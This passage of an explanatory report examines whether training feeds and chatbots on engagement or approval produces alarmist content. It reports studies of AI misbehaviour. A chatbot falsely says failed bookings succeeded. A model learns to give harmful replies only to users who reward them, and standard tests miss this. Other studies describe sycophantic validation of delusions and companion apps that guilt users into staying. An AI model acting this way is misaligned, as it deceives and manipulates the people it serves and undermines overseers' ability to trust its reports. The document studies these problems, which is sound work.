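| Jiang and colleagues | A model trained on Facebook users' clicks | Advertisements | Clicks, views, number of ads and variations |
| Krishnan and Evans | Similarity to successful Bluesky posts | Social media posts | Quality of the posts, stability of training |
| El and Zou | Choices by simulated people | Sales pitches, campaign statements, social media posts | Persuasiveness, five kinds of harm |
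| Scott and Roberts | A model trained on Reddit votes | Replies in conversations | Humour, sentiment, bias, toxicity, sycophancy, factual accuracy |

The evidence is strongest for sensational wording, because the change in the Upworthy experiment is far too large to be explained by how it was defined or measured. Training on audience response can also be accompanied by more false claims, but the direction of the change varied with the model, the audience and the training material. The evidence for more alarming claims is only indirect.

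Some of the evidence suggests that training on clicks might reduce fearful language. Fear words were associated with slightly fewer clicks on Upworthy, so a model could learn to avoid them while adding "shocking" to stories about injustice or generosity. Its headlines might then become much more sensational but no more frightening.

El and Zou's campaign statements suggest the opposite. In their example, the original model called a candidate a "defender of our Constitution" without saying who was attacking it. After each kind of training, it wrote of "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". This attacks opponents, but it is also an alarming claim because it describes a harm that is already happening. El and Zou counted it as populism, which rose with both models, both training methods and both kinds of audience.

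The increase in populism was modest, between 6% and 25% of the original rate, and not all populist language is alarming. A promise to stand up for ordinary families against the elite might count as populist without warning of anything. Still, of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that an audience's approval makes a model more alarmist. The alarm in the example is about political opponents.

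## Feeds that rank posts by predicted engagement

A ranker can fill a feed with alarming claims by selecting them from what people post, even if no model writes any of them. X's formula of weighted predictions is only one step in that process.

The platform first collects candidate posts, usually recent ones from accounts the user follows and some from accounts she doesn't. A model then predicts how likely she is to respond to each post in various ways. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's model predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The platform combines the predictions into a weighted score for each post, orders the posts by score, and uses what the user does next as training data for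 later predictions.

The weights a feed gives to different kinds of predicted engagement can determine whether an alarming post ranks first. X has weighted predicted replies up to 27 times as heavily as predicted likes (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*). Suppose three posts are competing for the top of a resident's feed. The probabilities are invented, and the scores count only likes and replies.

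| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts as 1 like | Score if a reply counts as 27 likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A video of a rescued dog | 6% | 0.1% | 0.061 | 0.087 |
| A neighbour's "They found lead in our water and told nobody" | 3% | 0.4% | 0.034 | 0.138 |
| The news site's "Two of 60 taps exceed lead limit" | 2% | 0.1% | 0.021 | 0.047 |

The dog post ranks first if replies and likes count equally. With the heavier weight on replies, the neighbour's post ranks first, although only half as many people would like it. Some of the replies might come from people pointing out that fifty-eight taps were clean, but the formula counts a correction the same as agreement.

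### Facebook's "angry" button

Facebook's experience suggests that changing the weights a feed gives to reactions can change what people see. *The Washington Post* reported the history in 2021 from leaked internal documents. From 2017, Facebook's ranker counted each emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes. Its data scientists later found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. In September 2020 Facebook cut the weight of "angry" to zero and set "love" and "sad" at two likes each. Its researchers found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were no less active on the site.

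That is encouraging because it suggests a platform can stop rewarding anger without losing its users. But the results come from the company's own tests, and anger isn't the same as alarm. A frightening post about lead could still do well through comments, shares and "sad" reactions.

X has since changed how it predicts engagement. The ranker it published in January 2026 uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, which X adapted from the Grok model. It learns from the sequence of posts a user has engaged with. The studies of X described below tested earlier versions, so their numbers may not apply to the current ranker.

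### The audit of Twitter in 2023

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets in the user's ranked timeline and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. A browser extension covered the screen during collection so that participants didn't see the tweets early. Participants then read all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they said what emotions they thought the author was expressing, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

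The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), anxiety (0.23) and sadness (0.22) than the newest-first tweets. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random ranked tweet would seem angrier than a random newest-first tweet about 63% of the time, and more anxious about 56% of the time. These percentages are rough, since many tweets presumably express neither emotion. The pattern was similar when GPT-4 labelled the tweets instead.

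Readers felt more of all four emotions the study measured. Anger rose by 0.27 standard deviations, anxiety and happiness by 0.12 each, and sadness by 0.09. The researchers had predicted that the ranked tweets would make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because a platform needs its users to come back. They were right only about happiness. Ranking by predicted engagement seems to have favoured tweets that provoked stronger feelings, especially anger.

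The difference was even larger for political tweets, where the ranked ones expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger. Ranked tweets also expressed more hostility to the other side and made readers feel worse about their opponents. Similarly, people who spread political rumours mostly pass on damaging claims about the other side.

Of the emotions measured, anxiety is the closest to alarm, and the result for it is about half the size of the result for anger. But a tweet can express anxiety without making an alarming claim, as when someone says she is dreading her driving test. Nobody checked whether the tweets were accurate either, so the audit can't show whether the ranker favoured exaggerated warnings or justified ones.

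The audit's comparison also couldn't separate the effect of how Twitter ordered posts by followed accounts from the effect of which strangers' posts it added. A newest-first timeline contains only accounts that the user follows and gives the most space to those that post most often, while a ranked timeline can include strangers.

### Other tests of ranked feeds

Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an experiment led by William Brady on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. The researchers assigned each of 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. One feed ranked posts by engagement, one showed the newest first, and one used a method the researchers call diversified extremity.

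This design has an advantage over audits of X, where outsiders can't be sure what else the company designed its ranker to do. "Bluesky's open architecture let us build the algorithms ourselves," Brady said in the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Detox for Social Media*. If an engagement feed built this way becomes more negative, the platform owner's politics can't be the reason.

The engagement feed had 13% to 17% more toxic content than the newest-first feed, 7.6% to 14.7% more negative emotional content, and 2.5% to 11.4% less positive emotional content, according to a summary of the published paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. These are relative changes. If 20% of the posts in a newest-first feed are negative, the largest increase would raise the share to only about 23%.

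Moral outrage rose much more, by up to 79% after the election. Outrage is usually about something somebody has done, so a feed could contain far more outrage without more warnings. "They lied to us about the water" expresses outrage and "Don't drink the water" is a warning, though many real posts would contain both.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment on X, which looked at who wrote the posts rather than at their emotions. In the summer of 2023, the experiment randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked feed or the newest-first feed for about seven weeks. Several hundred of them also ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds. The table shows who wrote those posts.

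| Type of account | Newest-first feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| News outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Entertainment | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Official accounts | 4.8% | 5.1% |
| Other | 4.5% | 4.7% |

The biggest change was that more than half of the news disappeared, and entertainment took up most of the space. This doesn't fit well with the idea that ranking for engagement mainly fills a feed with frightening news. The ranked feed probably contained fewer reports of wars, crimes and floods from news outlets, although activists also write about those.

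But seeing less news could still leave people with a more exaggerated picture of a danger. In the town with two contaminated taps, the ranker might drop the news site's report of the test results and keep an activist's claim that the mayor is poisoning children. People would then see fewer posts about lead, but the average one would exaggerate the danger more. Gauthier and colleagues didn't score posts for fear or accuracy, so we can't tell from their data how often this happens.

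Being extreme doesn't guarantee a post more reach either. When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users on the newest-first timeline. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared these users with a sample who had the ranked timeline. They measured the amplification of a set of tweets as

$$\text{amplification} = \frac{\text{share of ranked users who saw any of the tweets}}{\text{share of newest-first users who saw any of them}} - 1$$

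A party's amplification is 50% if 6% of users with the ranked timeline see at least one of its tweets, compared with 4% of users with the newest-first timeline. In the seven countries studied, the ranked timeline amplified every major party, in some cases by more than 200%. Contrary to what many people expected, it generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones. But it amplified partisan American news sources more than centrist ones under one of the two rating systems used.

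Since every party gained, a researcher would have to show that a ranker amplifies alarming posts more than calm posts about equally important subjects, not just that it amplifies them.

### Whether engagement rewards hostility

An experiment by Piccardi and colleagues complicates the idea that rankers trained on engagement pick hostile posts because hostility earns engagement. They moved hostile posts up or down people's feeds on X. A language model scored political posts on eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and a post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four. The changes cut some people's exposure to these posts by 91% and raised other people's by 23%.

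People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party about 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more rated it about 2.5 degrees colder. In surveys shown in the feed, people's anger moved by about five points out of 100 in the expected direction, and their sadness by about four. These emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey, so they seem to have been brief.

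The effect on engagement is less clear, since only the published version of the study found a drop in time spent and likes. It is also unclear whether calmer feeds raised or lowered likes per post. In the early version, people with calmer feeds liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group, but ScienceBlog reports that the published analysis found slightly higher engagement rates in the calmer feeds.

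A small loss of engagement wouldn't show that hostility was responsible for it. X had already ranked the posts to maximise expected engagement, so moving any large group of them down should reduce engagement. Demoting posts about football, for example, might also have led people to spend less time on the site. Demoting an equal number of randomly chosen political posts would have been a fairer comparison.

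Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This suggests that a ranker could make a feed more hostile just by showing more politics. At the start of the experiment, 32% of the posts in people's feeds were political and a third of those were hostile, so hostile political posts made up 10.6% of the feed. If a ranker raised the political share to 42% without favouring hostile posts, they would make up 13.9%, an increase of almost a third.

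Showing more political tweets can't explain the whole difference, however. In the 2023 audit, political tweets in the ranked feed were much angrier than those in the newest-first feed, so the ranker must also have favoured angrier political tweets.

The two results may be compatible because of how a ranker selects posts. Suppose hostility does attract engagement, and the ranker shows only posts that it predicts at least 5% of users will like. A hostile post might reach that threshold because it is hostile, and a moderate one because it is funny or important. Among the posts that people see, the two kinds could then get similar numbers of likes, even though hostility helped many posts get selected. To measure how hostility affects engagement, a researcher would need to include the posts that the ranker left out.

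Platforms probably do reward hostility, but only modestly, judging by these results and the earlier findings that mentions of opponents increase sharing and that hiding toxic posts reduces time on Facebook. The reward seems small enough that a platform could demote hostile posts without losing many users. None of these experiments ranked frightening posts higher or lower, so the findings may not apply to them.

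### Ranking by what users say they want

Rankers learn from what people do, which may differ from what they would choose if asked. Milli and colleagues found that people liked the ranked tweets only slightly more overall than the newest-first ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. They liked the ranked political tweets less than the newest-first political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet in Twitter's own earlier tests, people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline.

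The researchers used these answers to build a third timeline. Each tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't. The researchers kept the ten highest-scoring tweets of the roughly twenty each user had rated, breaking ties at random. The tweets in this stated-preference timeline were happier and less angry, sad and anxious than those in Twitter's ranked timeline.

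The timeline also contained less hostility, almost entirely because it left out tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, hostile tweets became much rarer and the timeline favoured the reader's own side less.

In the town, the mayor's supporters might say they don't want to see posts accusing him of letting lead into the water. A ranker that followed that preference would show them fewer such posts whether two taps had failed or fifty-eight. Ranking by stated preferences can reduce unwelcome alarm, but it can also show people fewer true warnings.

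The test had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, half of them picked by engagement ranking. With millions of posts available, a platform might find polite posts by opponents that users would be glad to read, or it might find an endless supply of posts flattering users' own side.

Platforms already use some stated preferences, such as answers to short surveys and clicks on a "Show less" button. At a workshop described by Milli and colleagues, 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that using surveys in ranking can improve user retention. But people answer surveys far less often than they click, so the answers are harder to predict, and engagement still dominates most rankings.

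A platform could also rank posts by whether they help people get the facts right. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes an experiment in which an "intelligence algorithm" made people's factual judgments more accurate than either engagement ranking or a random order did. Ranking this way would address excess alarm more directly than asking people what they like, since a good ranker of this kind would promote true warnings and demote false ones. It would be much harder to do with breaking news, when nobody yet knows the right answer.

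### AI-made misinformation

The AI-made fakes that people have caught on X are more cheerful than we would expect if rankers favoured alarming posts, since a ranker treats a machine-written post like any other. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2025) analysed 91,452 misleading posts that users had flagged through Community Notes, X's system for adding corrections. Those made with AI were more often entertaining and more positive in tone than other misleading posts. They tended to come from smaller accounts but were still more likely to go viral, and users considered them slightly less believable and less harmful.

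A fake video of a politician dancing might get plenty of likes and reposts without frightening anyone, so a feed that ranks posts by predicted engagement would likely spread it. This fits the experiment on X in which entertainment gained the most space.

The study is good evidence about conspicuous fakes but much weaker evidence about alarming text, because its sample includes only posts that volunteers noticed and considered worth correcting. Rumours on fact-checking sites are similarly limited to the ones fact-checkers chose. An absurd picture is easy to recognise as AI-made, but a plausible paragraph about poisoned water looks like something a worried neighbour might write. Volunteers could flag it without realising that a model wrote it, or miss it altogether.

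Unreliable news sources also seem to be rare in ordinary feeds. Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues report in *Supplementary Materials for The Elite Effect* that such sources supplied only 0.40% of the political news that people saw in the unaltered feeds of an experiment on X. That figure leaves out false claims that don't link to a news site, including most rumours. Still, it suggests that if a typical feed is too alarming, the main cause is more likely to be true stories that lack context, or posts by ordinary users and politicians, than unreliable news sources.

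### The ranker, the accounts and the writers

A feed could be alarming because the ranker places alarming posts higher, because the user follows alarming accounts, or because writers have learned that alarming posts get more engagement. Someone who follows several accounts about natural disasters will have a frightening feed however the posts are ranked.

The cleanest way to isolate the ranker's effect is to see which posts it moves up among those from accounts the user already follows. Epstein and colleagues did this for 715 American users of X in the autumn of 2024. They used a language model to label posts with 19 basic values from a standard psychological theory, such as tradition, caring and the security of society, and asked the users how much they cared about each value.

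The accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the correlation between those values and what the ranker promoted was slightly negative (−0.15), so the ranker wasn't just giving people more of what they had chosen to follow.

The security of society was one of the values it promoted most. This may or may not be a sign of alarm, because the label could apply both to a post that says crime is out of control and to one that thanks the fire brigade. Posts about caring for others and being dependable moved down.

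Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. People tended to like and repost posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and those that Democrats replied to ran slightly against their values. Someone who replies to argue with a post may cause the ranker to show her more posts she disagrees with, and the heavy weight on replies would make this worse. The explanation is plausible, but the data on individual behaviour include only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65, and the researchers say the idea still needs a causal test.

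The ranker also influences which accounts people follow. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, people who switched from the newest-first feed to the ranked one became more likely to follow conservative activists. Afterwards, their newest-first feeds had 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Switching the ranker off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it, apparently because they kept following the accounts it had led them to.

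The people who started on the newest-first feed had chosen it, so they may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Still, the result suggests that when an experiment switches a ranker off and finds little change, the ranker may already have had a lasting effect. It could have led someone to follow a frightening account, whose posts she would keep seeing in any kind of feed.

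These feeds can also change what people write, either because their alarming posts get more likes or because seeing many such posts makes writing one seem normal. Most of the evidence here concerns the second explanation. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments with 7,295 people on a simulated social network. Ranking by engagement filled feeds with moral and emotional political posts that favoured the reader's own side. People then overestimated how normal such posts were, and this was associated with a greater intention to write them.

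An intention to post on a simulated network is weak evidence about real behaviour, but a field experiment had a similar result. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts from users, those users wrote less toxic content. The researchers hadn't changed how many likes anyone's posts received, so they were probably responding to what they read.

If writers adapt to ranking, most experiments will underestimate its effects, because they change the feeds of a few hundred or a few thousand people while everyone else keeps writing for the old ranker. Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a summary by the team that tested alternative feeds during the 2024 election, argues that the effects it reports should be larger if a whole platform changes its ranking, because people who become less polarised also share less polarising material.

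The three causes can combine. Suppose 5% of the posts in a user's newest-first feed are alarming, and her platform then introduces ranking, which immediately raises the share she sees to 8%. Over the next year, she follows several accounts that the ranker showed her, and some writers she already followed start to copy the kinds of posts that do well.

| | Newest-first feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
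| When ranking begins | 5% | 8% |
| A year later | 7% | 10% |

An end-of-year audit will compare the ranked feed, where 10% of posts are alarming, with the newest-first feed, where 7% are, and attribute the difference of three percentage points to the ranker. Turning the ranker off will give the same estimate. But the share of alarming posts the user sees has risen by five points since ranking began. The comparison misses two of those points because the share in the newest-first feed has also risen, from 5% to 7%.

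Looking at the accounts separately can help to explain those two points. If the accounts she followed at the start now post alarming claims 6% of the time, up from 5%, then about one point comes from changes in what they write and the other from the accounts she has added. This doesn't prove that the writers were responding to the ranker, because they would also have had good reason to sound more alarmed if fifty-eight of the town's sixty taps had failed their test that year.

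## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

A resident who asks a chatbot whether her water is safe rates the answer without an audience. She therefore lacks some of the reasons people have for spreading bad news, such as looking well informed or loyal to their side. Research on rumours is also mostly about what people tell others, whereas a chatbot's reward depends on what people like to be told. The news is often about the user herself, and she won't enjoy hearing that she is ill, even if she enjoys a rumour about a rival's illness.

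Two earlier findings could still apply to chatbots. People found claims about hazards slightly more believable than claims about benefits, and they judged writers who mentioned a danger to be more competent. A chatbot that warns the resident about lead might therefore seem truthful and capable, but she might also give it a low rating because she was hoping to hear that her children were safe.

### What each signal rewards

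A thumbs up or down records what a user thought of one reply. A choice between two replies shows which one the user preferred, but not whether either was good. Conversation length, counted in messages the user sends, can conflict with return visits. If a chatbot wrongly tells the resident that her water is probably poisoned, she may send twenty frightened questions and never use the chatbot again. Training on conversation length would then reward a reply that training on return visits would penalise.

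Experiments at Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters, show how much these signals can differ. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models to predict how users would respond to a reply. They left the chatbot unchanged and used a reward model to pick one of four candidate replies. In a 30-day test on new users, they compared the chatbot using each of three reward models with the same chatbot using none.

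| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Selecting replies that kept users talking had about half as much effect on user retention as selecting replies that users didn't reject. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points either way, so the true gap could be smaller. In other tests, which used more data, reward models lengthened conversations by up to 70%.

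Star ratings were less useful. Users gave the maximum of four stars to 84% of the replies they rated. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length, but one that predicted ratings of at least two stars lengthened conversations by 8.7%. The ratings therefore seem to have been more useful for identifying bad replies than for distinguishing good ones from excellent ones.

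Irvine and colleagues didn't measure whether replies were alarming. In a chat with a fictional pirate, for example, a threat, a joke or a kiss could each keep a user talking, so engagement alone doesn't show that a reply was alarming.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The company finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As with a feed's ranking formula, changing the weights can change which reply scores highest. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much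 on short-term feedback.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

OpenAI writes that the model went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". So the updated model could have praised one user's business plan and agreed with another that her neighbours were plotting against her. OpenAI doesn't say how often either happened. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so we can't tell how much of the change in behaviour came from the ratings.

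### Simulated users who reward harm

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of ratings by simulating the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to be safe. Other models played users who wanted emotional support, a travel booking, advice about a risky decision or an opinion on politics. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model towards the highest-rated replies and away from the lowest-rated ones.

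Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use when a user wanted encouragement, said that bookings had succeeded when they had failed, and left out the bad consequences of risky actions. In these cases, training on approval made the replies less alarming than the facts warranted.

There was one exception. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of their trips instead. In one reply, it asked whether the user was sure about going to New York "with this weather". A groundless worry can therefore earn approval just by helping the model avoid admitting a failure, even if nobody likes bad news.

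In another experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. The model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and gave harmful replies only to them. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the change. The earlier formula for training with a penalty explains why the model gave these users harmful replies even though they were rare. The formula applies separately to each input, so if the model can tell two kinds of user apart, the best reply to one doesn't depend on how many there are of the other. Being rare matters only because the model may see too few examples to learn the difference.

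The experiment shows that a model can learn to treat users who reward harm differently from other users, if such users exist. It can't show how many real people would reward harm, because the researchers decided which simulated users would.

### Comforting users and confirming their fears

Users often seem to approve more of comforting replies. Lee (2026), in the Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One validated their views, one challenged them and one was a popular model with its default behaviour. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those with the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more and wrote longer replies. The default model had much the same effects as the validating one.

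Models also comfort people who blame themselves. In *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), simulated users described real social conflicts from Reddit to seven open models. In 6% to 20% of replies to users who blamed themselves, the models argued against blame that the evidence supported, compared with at most 5% for other users. A model that responds to health worries as it does to guilt will tell users that everything is fine.

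But agreeing with a frightened person can mean telling her that she is right to be afraid. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed transcripts in which ChatGPT spent nearly a month in 2025 encouraging a man called Allan Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. These claims were both alarming and flattering, because a greater danger made Brooks more important. Rewarding a chatbot for flattery could therefore lead it to alarm a user who would like to save the world.

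The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a *New York Times* investigation that found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show that the harm can be severe, but we can't infer from them how common it is, because the reporters were looking for such cases.

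Newer models seem to do this less. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, reviewers described GPT-4o reinforcing and escalating delusions in some conversations. One reviewer wrote that GPT-5 consistently challenged false claims but often began with a short statement that seemed to validate the user's conspiracy beliefs.

A sycophantic chatbot can mislead even a careful user without saying anything false. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated users who updated their beliefs by the rules of probability. Sycophancy still led some of them to become confident in false beliefs. *Always-sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this happened to half of them when the chatbot was always sycophantic. Limiting the chatbot to true statements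 reduced the problem but didn't end it, and neither did warning users that it might be sycophantic.

For example, suppose the resident thinks there is a 10% chance that the water company is hiding widespread contamination. The chatbot gives her five true facts, each twice as likely to turn up if there is a cover-up as if there isn't. If she assumes that it chose them impartially, her odds rise from 1:9 to 32:9, a probability of 78%. Five equally strong facts against a cover-up would have brought her back to 10%, but the chatbot left them out because they would have contradicted her.

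*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) separated the ways in which a user and a chatbot influence each other, and found that the strongest influence was the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies. Sycophancy may therefore not be the main thing that keeps these conversations going. A chatbot that raises a false alarm early may keep repeating it, even if the user would now prefer to hear that she was wrong.

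Lee reports that in a simulation at Georgia Tech, telling a chatbot not simply to agree led to 73.8% fewer replies that went along with delusions. The instruction would need careful wording, though, so that the chatbot doesn't argue with frightened people who are right, as the residents of Flint were about their water.

### The same question from a calm and an anxious user

Health questions are a good test because doctors can often say how much alarm the symptoms justify. Suppose two people each tell a chatbot that they have had mild stomach pain for three days, have no fever and are eating normally. Both ask whether they should see a doctor. One asks calmly, and the other adds that she has been reading about cancer all night and can't stop shaking.

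The chatbot could give a measured reply ("This usually passes, but see a doctor if it gets worse or doesn't go away"), a purely reassuring one ("Nothing to worry about") or an alarming one ("This could be cancer, so get tested urgently"). The anxious user might want comfort, or she might feel that everyone keeps dismissing her and want somebody to share her fear. The table gives made-up probabilities of a thumbs up.

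| Reply | Calm user | Anxious user who wants comfort | Anxious user who wants her fear confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 60% | 40% | 45% |
| Reassuring | 55% | 70% | 20% |
| Alarming | 10% | 15% | 65% |

In this example, the model starts out giving every user the measured reply 80% of the time and each of the other two replies 10% of the time. The reward is the chance of a thumbs up, β is 0.1, and the model can tell the three users apart. The earlier formula then implies that, after training, the calm user gets the measured reply 93% of the time. The user who wants comfort gets pure reassurance 71% of the time, and the user who wants her fear confirmed gets the alarming reply 48% of the time.

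If 90% of users are calm and 5% belong to each anxious group, the overall share of alarming replies falls from 10% to about 2.5%, even though one user in twenty gets nearly five times as many as before. A company that checked only the overall share would conclude that training on approval had made its chatbot less alarmist, and would miss this increase.

The result depends on how well the model can tell its users apart. If it can't distinguish the two anxious groups and they are equally common, both will get the alarming reply about 8% of the time. Memory of earlier conversations could make the problem worse by helping the model distinguish them.

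Models can pick up some of this from the way people write. In a separate test by Samanta and colleagues, simulated patients reported the same symptoms accurately, exaggerated them, played them down or insisted on a diagnosis they had found online. The best models eventually gave the patient's true style a probability of about 80%, but none reliably used it to correct their estimate of how urgent the case was.

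Such comparisons need to keep the medical facts constant. *MedRoundsQA* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, includes instructions for playing calm and anxious patients with abdominal pain. The sample anxious patient mentions that her father had abdominal cancer and the calm one doesn't, so a more urgent reply to the anxious patient might be correct.

### Too much warning and too little

Real chatbots sometimes recommend too much medical care and sometimes too little. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's health tool on 60 written cases, varying details such as the patient's race and sex. Where the right answer was clear, the tool recommended too much care in 65% of responses to minor cases and too little in 52% of responses to emergencies.

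The figure for emergencies comes from only two conditions, and an asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further test, the tool recognised every case of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection. For minor cases, it usually recommended a routine appointment and never the emergency department. This looks more like a tendency to choose the middle options than a general preference for alarm.

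Missing information explains much of the excess caution. When patients with minor problems reported only their symptoms, the tool recommended too much care 95% of the time. When they included findings such as test results, the rate fell to 34%. Most people asking from home won't have test results.

A patient's wording can also affect a model's medical advice. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five older models with doctors on cases rewritten in different tones, including emotional and anxious ones. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did, and rewording the cases often increased these recommendations. GPT-4o was about as accurate as the doctors on the original cases (92% compared with 91%), but its accuracy fell by ten points when the patient's language became more emotional or colloquial.

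This excess caution can affect what people decide to do. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* reports a randomised trial in which people judged how urgent various cases were before and after using ChatGPT. The share of cases needing only self-care that they identified correctly fell from 16.3% to 8.1%. The share of emergencies they recognised rose from 68% to 91%, but that change could have been due to chance.

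None of these studies compares a model before and after training on approval, so that training may not have caused the over-warning. Developers also have good reason to make a health chatbot cautious, because missing an emergency usually does more harm than sending someone to an unnecessary appointment.

The opposite risk is that a chatbot falsely reassures users who want to hear that they don't need to act. *MedPRESS* (2026) tests whether models abandon a justified warning under pressure. In one case, a patient with possible signs of a stroke feels mostly normal again and wants to wait for a routine appointment. When the chatbot objects, she accuses it of overreacting and says that people she knows wouldn't rush to get care. A model trained to please her would agree, which could be fatal.

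Reassurance and warnings can both bring an anxious user back. *Position* (2025), a paper on overcautious health advice, argues that unnecessary warnings can encourage compulsive checking, and that direct reassurance may bring relief but hinder recovery. *Can I Trust My Body?* (2026) is one person's record of three years of asking ChatGPT about panic symptoms. The replies sometimes eased the fear and sometimes started a new round of checking. If such a user returns every morning, training that rewards return visits will reinforce whatever the chatbot said.

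### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

Companion apps offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, and many earn money from advertising or subscriptions. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations on each app, saying goodbye after four exchanges. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user there, such as guilt, fear of missing out or a refusal to let the user go, with rates ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never used these tactics.

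The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each person chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and said goodbye, then received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative ones. On average, people sent another 0.23 messages and stayed for 16 seconds after the polite farewell. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. When the chatbot said it existed only for them and needed them, they sent 0.93 messages and stayed for 42 seconds.

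Curiosity worked much better than an appeal to the chatbot's distress. Anger also led people to send more messages, but guilt and enjoyment didn't explain the effects. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative farewell, three-quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave.

These messages pressure users but mostly don't warn of any danger. A chatbot could easily do both, for instance by telling the resident, as she says goodnight, that there is one more thing she should know about lead.

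The audit doesn't show that training on engagement produced the tactics. A company could have asked for them in the chatbot's instructions, or a model could have learned them from romantic fiction. Chai had published its work on longer conversations two years earlier, yet it had the lowest rate of the five apps that used the tactics. In a final experiment, the tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive. A system might therefore learn to plead with people if it is trained on conversation length, but to let them go if it is trained on return visits.

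### What companies say they optimise

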